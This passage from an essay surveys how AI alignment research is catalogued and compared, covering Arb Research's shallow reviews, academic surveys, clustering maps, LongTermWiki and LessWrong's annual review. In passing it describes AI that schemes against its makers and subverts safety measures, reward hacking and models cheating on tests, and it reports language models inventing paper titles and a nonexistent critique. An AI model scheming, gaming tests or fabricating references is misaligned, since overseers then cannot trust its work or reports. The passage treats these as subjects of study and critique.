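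Richard Ngo's grid is simpler. One axis is the kind of research, such as engineering, studying behaviour or studying how a system thinks. The other is the target case, meaning how difficult a situation the agenda seems to be designed for, which in 2025 was average, pessimistic or worst. The team did not stick closely to the nine boxes, because many agendas involve two kinds of research, and in 2024 some were given a fourth kind, "maths/philosophy".

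The grid could have revealed conflicts between agendas. Control researchers, for instance, target the worst case. They assume that AI is misaligned and actively trying to get round safety measures, and they look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Arb Research puts control in its black-box safety category alongside iterative alignment, whose listed assumptions include that no system develops an objective of its own. A company can use both, with control as a backup in case training fails. But a funder with money for only one needs to know how likely AI is to work against its makers, and the entries have no field for that estimate.

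The 2025 review compares rivals side by side only in a table of five AI companies. All have fewer than 5 per cent of their staff on safety, and their average scores from three outside assessments range from 17 to 51 per cent. These figures describe companies, however, and a high score is little evidence that a company's research agenda is good.

### Assumptions that nobody had stated

An entry's theory of change can be far from anything the agenda's researchers have said, as it is for iterative alignment, even though it looks like their own view.

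In 2023 Gavin called this work prosaic alignment and listed its "imputed assumptions", which include the four from the first section and the idea that AI will have trouble deceiving people without practice. He named some of the groups involved, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but noted that he had not seen any of them state these views. Separately, he wrote the strongest version he could of the theory of change, which is that developers can see and correct some of the ways a model exploits a flawed measure of success, and that this might reduce the risk, "maybe a lot".

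The 2024 edition drops the strongest version and presents the list of assumptions as the theory of change, with the word "imputed" in brackets. It adds the assumption that training a model to do what people want will also teach it to avoid what they do not want. The team also dropped the name "prosaic alignment", on the principle that people should be able to endorse the names others give their work, but did not apply this principle to the assumptions it attributed to them.

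By 2025 Arb Research had also dropped the word "imputed". It gives the list once, as the "general theory of change" for the whole family of iterative methods, and adds an opening assumption that language models do not seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI. The quotation marks around the text may be meant to show that it is a caricature, but a newcomer would probably take it for something a researcher had said.

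The website has a separate page for each agenda in the family. The list appears as the theory of change on *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and again, identical except for the quotation marks, on *Inference-time: Steering* (2025). The team or the software probably copied the family's text to each page. *Inoculation prompting* names Alex Turner and Alex Cloud as researchers, so a reader could easily conclude that they think language models are not very dangerous.

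The list is a particularly bad match for inoculation prompting. Researchers have found that a model that learns to misbehave in a small way, such as cheating on a test, may become more inclined to misbehave in general. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model to misbehave during training, hoping it will treat cheating as following an instruction and won't cheat when the instruction is absent. They do this because they worry that ordinary training teaches more than its designers intended, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption that training for good behaviour will take care of the bad.

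Steering fits a little better, because it helps if models have roughly human concepts to steer with. But steering does not require language models to be harmless or alignment to be superficial. The 2024 entry on activation engineering had a more modest theory of change, in which steering adds one more layer of defence to a collection of partial methods. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) has a similar theory for classifiers and monitors, which are meant to prevent harm even if the underlying model is unsafe. Either theory would have been closer to why people work on steering.

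The steering page also has a smaller mistake. The team defines the agenda as changing a model's behaviour without touching its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the first paper on the page is *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*.

This would be easy to prevent. An entry could show whether the theory of change came from the researchers or the reviewers, as entries did in 2023 and 2024. Some entries already quote the people they describe.

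### Other ways to divide the field

In 2025 a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI posted a different taxonomy of technical AI safety, warning that it was probably biased towards the areas the researcher knew best. Its eight groups of topics look more like the table of contents of a machine-learning textbook.

The two schemes group many topics differently. In the postdoc's taxonomy, debate is close to value learning, in a group about giving AI the right objectives. Unlearning is next to work on reading a model's internals, and agent foundations is next to formal proofs about software. Corrigibility is one of several examples of what can go wrong under strong optimisation. The taxonomy also covers privacy, model theft, watermarking and fairness, none of which has its own agenda in the shallow review.

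The postdoc includes monitoring a system while it runs and confining it to a sandbox, both control techniques, but does not include control itself as a topic. A newcomer would find the techniques without the assumption behind them, that the system may be trying to defeat them. Natural abstractions also has no obvious place.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them. The part on building systems follows the steps of an engineering project, from defining the system's purpose to designing it and checking that it works as specified. Governments can use this to see which stage lacks research. But this order only works if people can define a system's purpose and check the result before they rely on it, which some frameworks, including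 Soares's, deny.

None of the three schemes categorizes agendas by how they contradict each other. Shah and Cottier's map sorted by disagreement, but it covered arguments and did not have to include every group.

### The case for an index

Arb Research calls the 2025 edition "substantially a list of lists" and says its team are specialists in almost none of it. The reviewers want to help readers look up something they half remember, show new researchers their options and the standing criticisms, and tell everyone whom to ask for "actual information". They never claimed to be comparing agendas, and in 2024 they added that they did not comment on quality, linking instead to one researcher's choice of the year's best work. Gavin's own opinions were an opening section of the review in 2023, but by 2025 they had grown so long that he published them separately.

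One person had told the team not to do the 2024 review because its length would mislead people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The team disagreed, but warned readers that activity is not the same as progress.

The best argument for keeping the reviews shallow came from a reader of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, who had written an opinionated assessment of someone else's agenda about three times. Each took about 100 hours, which was enough to state the disagreement clearly but not to resolve it. At that rate, one person would need nearly four years of full-time work to assess the 75 or so agendas in the 2025 edition, and many of them would change in that time.

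But there is a lot of room between two hours and 100. Thomas and Eli spent about three hours on each approach and still said what they doubted and, sometimes, what would change their minds. Their opinions were quick and sometimes wrong, and several of the people concerned corrected them. A review with an opinion in each entry would attract more of these corrections, and readers would learn more about an agenda from the corrections than from its list of outputs.

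A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* asked for a one-screen table with the core problems along one side. The 2025 website comes close, with a count of the agendas under each problem. It shows, for example, that 26 agendas are meant to help with AI that fools its supervisors. But readers still have to open each of the 26 to find out which depend on assumptions rejected in the others.

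## Academic surveys and machine-assisted maps

University researchers also survey alignment, mostly for students and for colleagues from other parts of machine learning. They publish in journals and on preprint servers and mostly cite other papers, so they can easily miss the large amount of work that exists only as forum posts. In a 2022 survey by Jacques Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main place for sharing research.

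### Training, testing and governing

In *AI Alignment* (2023), Ji, Qiu and colleagues tried to cover the whole field for beginners. Most of the lead authors were at Peking University. By February 2024 they had produced a fourth version and a website with tutorials and readings.

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* defines an aligned system as robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical, and divides research into four areas. Learning from feedback means training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and learning under distribution shift means making good behaviour carry over to situations unlike those in training. The survey groups these two areas as "forward alignment", the effort to make a system aligned. Assurance (testing systems and studying their internals) and governance make up "backward alignment", the effort to find out how aligned a system is and limit the harm if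 it isn't.

This scheme sorts the field and partly provides common criteria, since a table lists the objectives each area serves. But it follows the steps of building a system with deep learning, so agent foundations and natural abstractions have no obvious place in it. Ji and colleagues don't include a chapter on how they searched for work, so readers can't tell whether they considered these agendas and left them out.

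They do use forum writing, though in their introduction mostly to explain why alignment matters. Their case for existential risk comes from a series Richard Ngo published on the Alignment Forum in 2020. The argument has four steps: people build superintelligent AI, it pursues large-scale goals, those goals conflict with what people want, and people lose control of the future as a result. They also cite Christiano's 2019 post on how AI might go wrong, the source of the "you get what you measure" scenario in Nanda's overview.

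They come closest to a comparison when they discuss two causes of misalignment. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a flawed measure without doing what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, when researchers moved the coin in the game CoinRun, an agent that had learned to play the game often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

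Ji and colleagues admit that the two failures can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a model trained to be helpful and harmless sometimes gives harmful details. If the people scoring its answers would have marked these down, the model has misgeneralized. If they tended to reward answers that looked more helpful, it has learned what they taught it. Better scoring would help in the second case but might do nothing in the first. This analysis is useful, but it compares two ways of failing within one framework.

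### Eighteen unsolved problems

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) organise their survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by what researchers do not know. The 42 authors describe 18 challenges in three groups: understanding language models scientifically, developing and deploying them, and dealing with their effects on society. They add more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation.

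"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" calls a challenge foundational if assuring safety would be very hard without overcoming it. Among these, it gives priority to challenges that are ready for research, relevant to current and forthcoming models, and "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)". It does not try to survey any area completely.

The rule against speculation is sensible advice for a doctoral student, but it favors problems that can be studied now. Soares's sharp left turn would have trouble qualifying, because he expects present systems to give little advance evidence of it. Someone who shares his view would say that the survey leaves out the main problem because it is hard to study.

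Anwar and colleagues use the definition of alignment from a 2018 post by Christiano, in which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what some person intends. They take that person to be the developer, so a system that faithfully serves a malicious developer counts as aligned, and they point out that alignment could make such a system more dangerous. Ji and colleagues want AI to behave in line with human intentions and values, and the same system would presumably fail that test. A student who reads both surveys could easily miss this difference, as with the two senses of "corrigible".

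The challenges are self-contained, and Anwar and colleagues tell readers to take them in any order. This separates some questions whose answers depend on each other. For example, scalable oversight and the mismatch between human and AI concepts fall under different challenges, but a person's ability to judge an AI's work may depend on whether the two share concepts, as the trial of debate and natural abstractions in the first section suggested.

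On the five-step test, this survey lists and sorts, and in at least one place it comes close to a crux. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Anwar and colleagues ask whether this is sophisticated pattern-matching or mesa-optimization, in which the trained network searches for whatever best meets some objective. If it is mesa-optimization, Hubinger's worry about inner alignment becomes more pressing, because that objective might not be the one developers chose. Researchers can investigate this question in current models. Most of the other headings describe gaps in knowledge, not disputes.

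### A survey of one archive

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) used a more explicit procedure, starting with 790 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. A program scored the words and two-word phrases in the abstracts by tf-idf, which is high when a term is frequent in one text and uncommon in the others. It then grouped terms that tend to occur together into topics and assigned each abstract to the topic that fitted it best.

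The researchers used these topics and the judgements of human annotators to narrow the set to 497 papers about alignment. Many of the excluded papers presumably used "alignment" in another sense, such as the linguistic one of matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. The researchers classed 206 of the remaining papers as purely technical and 291 as sociotechnical, meaning concerned with how AI fits in with people and institutions.

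The annotators recorded each paper's alignment target. They marked 62 papers as aiming at safety and 69, about a quarter of the total, as having no clear target. This satisfies the third step of the test, since they asked the same question about every paper and counted those without a clear answer. With so many targets unclear, some apparent disagreements between the papers may only be differences in unstated aims.

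This procedure limits coverage. The archive contains no forum posts, and when the researchers set aside the technical papers, they removed most of the kind of work that the shallow reviews track.

### Maps drawn by computer

Software can also group a literature without a predefined scheme. The simplest maps only count words. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) presents a word cloud drawn from titles and abstracts, with terms sized by tf-idf, and examines which terms appear together. It also reports that publications have grown steadily since 2016, and assumes that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason.

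In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues went further and included forum posts alongside papers. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They collected alignment texts, mainly from the Alignment Forum and a preprint server. The number of preprints seemed to fall in recent years, but they traced this to a fault in their data and corrected the dataset.
2. They used a language model called SPECTER to turn each text into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding. Its makers had trained SPECTER on citations, so that papers linked by a citation get similar numbers.
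3. They grouped the texts with k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until little changes.
4. They drew the result as a flat map with UMAP, which reduces each embedding to two numbers while trying to keep neighbouring texts close together.

The academic survey *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes the field using five clusters identified in earlier work.

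| Cluster | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that take actions in a real or simulated environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| Foundational work | Theory meant to guide the rest of alignment research |
| Tool alignment | Systems that do not act for themselves, including language models, and the work on interpreting and overseeing them |
| AI governance | Social and political factors in the arrival of advanced AI |
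| Value alignment | Working out what people prefer and keeping AI from acting against it |

The clusters are less natural than they look. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, so there are five partly because a person or a rule chose that number. K-means also puts each text in exactly one group, whereas *Ten Hard Problems* gives adversarial training as an example of both agent and tool alignment. The map is also dated, because language models counted as tools in 2022 but companies now run them as agents that work for hours on their own, so much of the tool cluster would have to move.

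Most people in the corpus had written only a few articles, while six had written more than 60 each, so the vocabulary of a few prolific authors probably shaped the map.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) applies similar methods to two literatures, AI safety and AI ethics. The researchers embedded each document, drew the maps with UMAP and coloured them by topic using BERTopic. They also measured how close the documents in each literature were to the average document in the other. The two literatures became more similar over time, mostly because safety papers moved towards ethics.

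This could mean that safety researchers had taken up questions from ethics, but the researchers using the maps also suggest that scientists' growing use of generative AI for writing may make everyone's prose more alike. They used the maps when drawing up their taxonomies but otherwise left them out of the discussion, because the maps were too coarse to interpret without reading the papers.

### What similar text can reveal

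Machine-assisted maps can show how fast a literature is growing, which topics people discuss together, and which groups of writers use separate vocabularies. The last is valuable in alignment, because a large gap between two groups could prompt someone to check whether both depend on the same claim.

Machine-assisted maps are poor at finding disagreement. Kirchner and colleagues warned that similar text does not imply a similar method or agenda. A post that attacks debate uses much the same words as one that defends it and probably cites the same papers, so an embedding will tend to place the two close together. People can also depend on the same assumption without sharing any vocabulary. Ought's literature-review tool and the theory of amplification both rest on the idea that AI can do hard tasks in pieces, but a program comparing their descriptions might place them far apart.

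*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scores 94 papers by hand against a rubric of philosophical positions about value, deliberately avoiding automated methods. The rubric captures positions that a clustering program would miss. The paper builds its sample from four highly cited seed papers, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences and a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. All four seeds belong to the tradition of training models on human judgements, so readers can learn about that tradition's assumptions from the sample, but little about its critics.

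Another common standard concerns evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) registered a plan to check at least 30 papers for five yes-or-no markers of good practice, with two people to code each paper. The papers came from four sub-areas: learning from human feedback, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. None of the papers on human feedback or interpretability tested the worst case, and the study cited this as a sign that only a few communities do so. This is weak evidence, because each sub-area had only seven or eight papers. The approach is still promising, because people who disagree about what alignment is might still agree that a safety claim needs a worst-case test.

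### Invented titles in the 2025 shallow review

Arb Research tried automated clustering for the 2025 shallow review but abandoned it because the results were poor. It also asked a language model to revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, which worked no better. On the *Methodology* page of the review's website, the team explains what it did use models for.

After collecting about 300 links by hand, the team could no longer keep up, so it built programs that used language models to read some of the web pages, extract details about each item, discard irrelevant links and guess which agenda the others belonged to. Models also did some of the final formatting. The team gave them one simple task at a time and reports that it watched the results closely. The models still missed things systematically, so people went through the filtered links again and reclassified them. Ten friends then read the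 roughly 80-page draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

A commenter from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, found errors that had got through all of this. They were in the entry on "Neglected Approaches", an agenda that looks for promising ideas other researchers have overlooked. The links to its three listed outputs were correct, but the titles, which sounded like AE Studio's work, appeared to be made up. The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not seem to exist. Its link was dead and contained the words "example-critique". The commenter supplied the real outputs and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

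When another reader asked how much of the review AI had written, a member of the team replied that they had written all of it themselves and pointed to their published account of how they had used models. Both could be true, since people could have written the descriptions while a model filled in the titles. The critique's address looks like sample text that a model copied or made up to complete a form.

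Arb Research had promised to edit in corrections. The entry still lists three outputs, the same number the commenter objected to, so it is unclear from the count whether the team replaced the titles.

A reader who follows a link with a wrong title still reaches the right paper. The invented critique is worse because critiques are the only part of an entry that records opposition to an agenda, and a newcomer might believe that somebody had made a serious case against this one. Experts reading quickly might miss both errors because the inventions were plausible, but a simple program could have caught them by opening each link and comparing the page's title with the one in the review.

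### LongTermWiki

Ozzie Gooen, who built the 2025 review's website, has gone much further in using AI with LongTermWiki, a reference work on AI risk and related subjects that he described as "written fully with LLMs". He made it mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Workshop*, a guide to building research websites with the same tool, describes the wiki as about 640 pages long and the result of months of repeated work.

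Gooen put the cost of a basic page at $3 to $6 and a better one at $10 to $30. Even at the lowest rate, 640 pages would cost about $2,000 before revisions. Shah spent at least 700 hours on the first year of his newsletter.

The tables in LongTermWiki's *AI Alignment* look more like a comparison than anything in the shallow reviews. One table lists nine approaches with the maturity, main limitation and place in Ji and colleagues' scheme of each. Debate, for instance, is listed under forward alignment, with robustness as its primary principle. The table lists only one principle for each approach, although Ji and colleagues stressed that research areas and objectives do not match one to one.

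Another table covers the same questions for six techniques, but it reports how well each works in different units. It lists user satisfaction for human feedback, judges' accuracy for debate, and, for amplification, the number of levels into which people split a task, so readers can't use these figures to rank the techniques. The page also gives the field a B for current effectiveness and a C- for scalability, but Gooen warned that any grade or percentage without a citation might be a guess by Claude.

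The summary at the top of the page gives debate's effect on a judge's accuracy as a rise from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent "in controlled experiments", without mentioning that the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. That detail appears much further down. The result provides very little evidence about whether debate helps a person judge a hard question, and the gains mostly disappeared in later experiments with weaker AI judges.

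The page's star ratings for its sources seem to depend on the publisher. Preprints get three stars, while material on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own sites gets four. OpenAI's study of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, appears twice, with four stars for the company's web page and three for the preprint. Christiano's 2018 writing on amplification has no rating.

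Some of the page's references have the same kind of error as Arb Research's. It lists the 2018 debate paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei as "Debate as Scalable Oversight", but the title is *AI safety via debate*. It labels a paper by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans "Kenton et al. (2021)". The opening paragraph includes a note that an empty page has "no actual content visible for evaluation".

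On the five-step test, the wiki lists, sorts, appears to apply common criteria and gives grades, but its tables skip the cruxes. A reader who disagrees with the C- for scalability therefore cannot tell which belief to dispute. According to a notice on the site, the wiki has not been actively maintained since May 2026. Writing it took little effort, but keeping hundreds of pages accurate still needs people who know the subject, and judging by the errors so far, this seems to be the harder part.

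### Surveys that AI systems write for each other

In the experiments reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems both wrote and read a survey. Four "librarian agents" first reviewed earlier methods for correcting a particular fault in a model. Five automated researchers then read the survey and tried to correct the fault. Each proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model within a fixed budget. A separate evaluator scored the results on data the researchers could not see. The researchers posted their scores to a shared forum and continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

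This arrangement protects against some of the errors in Arb Research's review and LongTermWiki. If a librarian invents a promising method, the automated researchers may waste a few hours on it, but the evaluator will show that it does not work. This protection requires a fault that people have already defined and a test that measures it. No such test exists for the disagreement between Soares and Christiano, so an invented argument in a survey of their positions could survive until someone checked it against what they wrote.

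## LessWrong's annual review: judging posts a year later

LessWrong's users wait a year or more, then return to the posts that still seem important and vote on them. This gives them a way to judge arguments that no experiment can settle. The review covers every subject on the site, from indoor lighting to nuclear war, and has included many of the best-known posts on alignment.

Each review is named after the year its posts were published, so the 2020 Review took place in the winter of 2021–22. According to LessWrong's *2020 Review*, the organisers wanted to improve writers' long-term feedback and rewards, and to build common knowledge. Gavin later found that alignment research lacked common knowledge.

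### From nomination to ranking

The LessWrong team compares the process to peer review. It has changed in its details but usually goes like this:

1. For two weeks in December, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs two of these votes to go forward.
2. For about four weeks, users write reviews and argue about them. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote.
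3. For two weeks, users vote on the posts that remain.
4. The team publishes a ranking, in recent years in early February, and features the top posts on a page called Best of LessWrong.

Posts are between one and two years old when they are reviewed. The team wanted enough time to pass for the initial excitement to fade and for people to notice flaws.

In the 2020 Review, the organisers asked reviewers what a post had added to the conversation, whether its reasoning was sound, and how they knew. They also suggested checking whether the post's speculations had come true and, if it took a side in a continuing controversy, whether it included or at least linked to the main criticisms. Following that last suggestion would help a lot in comparing frameworks, but it was optional.

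A post needs a review to reach the final vote, but its author can apparently write that review. One user reported reviewing all of their own posts that did not yet have one.

### What a vote costs

LessWrong uses quadratic voting, in which each voter has a fixed budget of points and strong votes use disproportionately more of it than weak ones. In the textbook version, a vote of strength n takes n² points, so raising a vote from 8 to 9 takes 17 points, compared with 1 point for raising it from 0 to 1.

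A voter with 100 points could give one post +9 (81 points), another +4 (16 points) and three others +1 (1 point each), for a total vote strength of 16. They could instead give +1 to 100 posts, for a total of 100. Concentrating points on a favourite therefore lowers the total strength of their votes. To get the most from the budget, a voter should make each vote proportional to how much they value the post, so a post they value three times as much as another should get a vote three times as strong.

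The voting scale runs from −9 to +9, as users discussed under LessWrong's *2020 Review Final Voting*, so people can also use points to lower a post's score.

A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, the points earned from other users' votes. In the first review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could take part. Later the team let everyone vote but gave these users three times the weight. For posts from 2023, it replaced the cut-off with a sliding scale, described in LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Users soon reach a weight of about 6, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have 14. A +4 vote from a user with a weight of 14 therefore adds 56 to a post's total, slightly more than the 54 added by a +9 from a user with a weight of 6.

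In LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, the winner depended on whose votes were counted. Among all users, it was microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities. Among users with 1,000 karma, and among members of the Alignment Forum, it was Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. The top ten was otherwise almost the same in each group.

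### Turnout and the share of AI posts

| Year of posts | Nominated | Reached the final stage | Reviewers | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not given | 75 | 39 | 59 |
| 2020 | 400 | 121 | Not given | 211 |
| 2023 | 662 | 209 | 100 | 408 |
| 2024 | 671 | 196 | 94 | 363 |

The figures for 2018 come from Ben Pace's *2018 Review*, which counted 430 eligible voters, so about one in seven took part. Turnout grew after the vote opened to everyone, but most voters cast few votes. Only 161 of the 408 voters on the 2023 posts cast six or more. A year later it was 135 of 363, according to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

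AI has taken up a growing share of the top posts. A file in the site's code, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, lists 69 of the roughly 250 winners from 2018 to 2022 under "ai", including 14 from 2018 and 19 from 2022. This undercounts AI posts, because some, such as "Let's think about slowing down AI", are under "optimization". Going by their titles, at least 26 of the top 50 posts from 2023 are about AI.

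The review of 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025, and the results came out on 7 February 2026. Users had written 4,826 posts in 2024, and about one in seven got a nomination. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place and had six posts in the top 50. The review of 2025 posts had not started by early October 2026. If it keeps to the usual timetable, nominations will open in December and the results will come out in February 2027.

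### Rivals on the same list

Voters can select posts that contradict each other, since both can be worth reading. The winners from 2022 include Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and Christiano's reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". The winners from 2018 include Yudkowsky's criticism of Christiano's amplification proposal and a sympathetic guide to Christiano's agenda.

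In the 2020 Review, the organisers asked for votes on posts that people thought had made a significant intellectual contribution. Both sides of a good argument can do that, so voters weren't mistaken to choose both, but the list doesn't show which side convinced people.

Posts with opposing views can also be voted on in different years by different people, so no voter has to weigh one against the other. Hubinger's eleven-proposals paper, which judges plans partly by outer and inner alignment, was among the winners of the 2020 Review. Alex Turner's "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems", whose title is an objection to dividing the problem that way, was among the winners of the 2022 Review.

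The ranking of posts from 2023 puts several frameworks close together:

| Place | Post | Framework or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion | Getting useful work from AI that may be working against its makers |
| 14 | Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques | Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts |
| 17 | Natural Latents: The Math | Theory behind natural abstractions |
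| 24 | Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment | Allowing an AI to act only with a proof of safety |
| 26 | Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability | Criticism of research on models' internals |
| 46 | Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety | Gavin's catalogue |
| 47 | The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023 | Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents |
| 74 | Towards Monosemanticity | A method for reading models' internals |
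| 127 | Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn | Criticism of Soares's central argument |

The last row doesn't show that voters considered the rebuttal and rejected it, even though Soares's original post on the sharp left turn was a winner from 2022. They might equally have found the rebuttal hard to follow or been tired of the subject.

Reviewers of 2024 posts on LessWrong sometimes explained their votes, and their reasons varied. One gave a post +4 and said they would have given it +9 if it were better argued. Another gave a post +4 for being beautifully written and including opposite examples. Another voted against a post about the average researcher in a field because its hypothesis seemed false. Another found a post's advice obvious but voted for it because other people had disagreed with the advice. Each reason is sensible, but the total of such votes doesn't measure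 agreement with anything.

Syntheses can do well under this system. The winners include Hubinger's paper, Larks's 2018 charity comparison and Soares's criticism of other people's plans. The LessWrong team used to print the best posts as books, but a member of the team gave Larks's reviews as an example of posts it skipped because they were very long and of little use three years later.

### When one framework reviewed another

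Written reviews leave more room for disagreement than votes do, and the team pays for good ones. In the first year, Vanessa Kosoy won the biggest prize for reviewing, $300, which LessWrong announced in December 2020. She reviewed three posts, including one by Shah on whether rational agents must pursue goals and one by Christiano on what "alignment" means. Both were among that year's winners. Kosoy was still the most prominent reviewer of the 2024 posts, and the organiser who announced the results praised her for having a coherent worldview and reviewing posts that others neglected.

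Hubinger's eleven-proposals paper was received much more warmly, with two enthusiastic reviews. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called it the best overview of the field he knew of, said he used it to bring others up to speed, and thought its four criteria were a good framework. The other reviewer thought it might be one of the most important texts of the decade and promised a vote of 9. Kokotajlo's review won him a $100 prize from the LessWrong team, and an organiser said it had probably helped the post rank highly.

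The review came a year and a half after the paper and added mostly praise. Neither reviewer addressed the doubts that readers had raised in 2020, such as Shah's about the outer-alignment criterion, or discussed the plans that the criteria could not cover.

Cotra's report was examined more closely. Kokotajlo, who also reviewed this one, thought that everybody should start from her model, but that she had overestimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, so it would probably arrive sooner than she projected. Yudkowsky had already written a critical response, and Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker, had answered him. The organisers planned to publish both alongside the report so that later readers would see the dispute as well as the winning report. This is probably the best thing the review has done to help readers compare views, although the argument itself took place in separate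 posts.

"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign", a theoretical post, was harder to judge. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of making predictions. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. The post sets out Christiano's argument that some of these programs would contain intelligent beings who could steer the predictions for their own ends, which is why Hubinger marked microscope AI down on outer alignment. Wentworth had long thought the argument overlooked major counterarguments, but he wrote them up only when the review prompted him to. One natural reason to doubt the argument is a mathematical guarantee that, in the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts about as well as the best program available, so the beings would have few chances to give bad predictions before losing influence. Wentworth and Kosoy both won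 prizes for their reviews, and the post was still among the winners.

Wentworth also criticised the top-ranked post from 2023, the control paper by Redwood Research and its collaborators. In "The Case Against AI Control Research", he considered separately, for each stage of AI progress, how dangerous scheming (an AI secretly working against its makers) is and what else has to go right. This fits his belief that checking an AI's work is hard. The organiser who published the results said that no other review had changed his worldview so directly, though he did not fully agree with it. Voters still ranked the control paper first, perhaps because they disagreed with Wentworth or because they thought a paper could be important even if its agenda was a mistake.

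The best direct comparison in the 2024 reviews is between two proposals for corrigible AI. In Max Harms's proposal, CAST, corrigibility is the AI's only basic goal, and every other goal serves it. In Seth Herd's, DWIMAC, the AI does what its instructions mean and checks with the person in charge. The reviewer thought Herd's version slightly less likely to cause harm. But if danger came too fast for anyone to give instructions, Herd's AI would not react, while Harms's would guess what its overseer wanted. The reviewer would therefore prefer Harms's if a conflict between AI systems came at a critical moment. Because the review identifies the situation that decides the choice, people who disagree can discuss how likely that situation is. The proposals come from the same part of the field, though, and Harms and Herd already agree that corrigibility is the right aim.

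Reviewers also judged a 2024 post by Wentworth, which argued that most alignment researchers were "streetlighting", or working on whatever is easiest to study, like a man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. One reviewer, who had paid the post little attention when it came out, now found many parts of it insightful but gave it +4 instead of +9, partly because Wentworth seemed to assume that researchers should work backwards from the hardest part of the problem. Soares makes much the same assumption, and many of the people he criticised rejected it.

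Authors sometimes revise their claims in these reviews. One author, reviewing their own 2024 post about evolution and alignment, wrote that it was badly written and had deserved the criticism it got, then restated its claim more narrowly. The author agreed that evolution failed to make people care only about spreading their genes, but had meant to question some people's stronger suggestion that it could never have succeeded. This matters because Nanda, Soares and others use evolution to explain why training may fail. The restatement is much easier to assess than the original, but people who read only the original will have missed it.

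"Thoughts on Human Models", a 2019 post, argued for avoiding AI that models people, the restriction that Hubinger's STEM AI depends on. In the comments on LessWrong's *2019 Review Voting Results*, a reader who considered it one of the five or so most important posts on AI safety in five years was surprised that it ranked so low. One of its authors was sad but not surprised. He thought the main problem was that neither he nor the post offered a workable alternative. If he was right, the low rank reflects what researchers could do with the idea more than whether it was correct.

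### Voting against a subject

During the vote on posts from 2022, a LessWrong user worried that AI posts would beat posts on other topics because AI had become the main topic and had brought in new readers, not because the AI posts were better. The user thought this would discourage people from writing about anything else. Much of the AI material was also too technical for the user to cast an informed vote on it.

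The user also pointed out a weakness in the voting rule. Because weak votes use so little of a voter's allotment, the best way to shift the ranking of many posts is to give +1 to every post on a subject you like and −1 to every post on one you don't. The user estimated that one person could create a two-point gap between the two groups across 250 posts. Under the weights introduced a year later, the gap would be 28 points for the most powerful voters. The user proposed two separate rankings, perhaps a top 25 each, which would remove the incentive to vote this way.

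An organiser replied that the team would probably keep separating AI posts from others when displaying the top 50. If AI posts took most of the places, the team might include posts on other subjects from further down the list, though probably not past 75th. He didn't want to skew the results too much. This would help readers find posts on other subjects, but the incentive would remain, because every post would still compete in one ranking. The results for 2023 again appeared as a single list.

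There is no sign that many people vote this way, and most cast too few votes to try. The problem would remain with two rankings because it also applies within alignment. Someone who thinks control research is a distraction could give −1 to every post about it and +1 to every post on agent foundations, and the totals would not show whether that person had read and judged each post.

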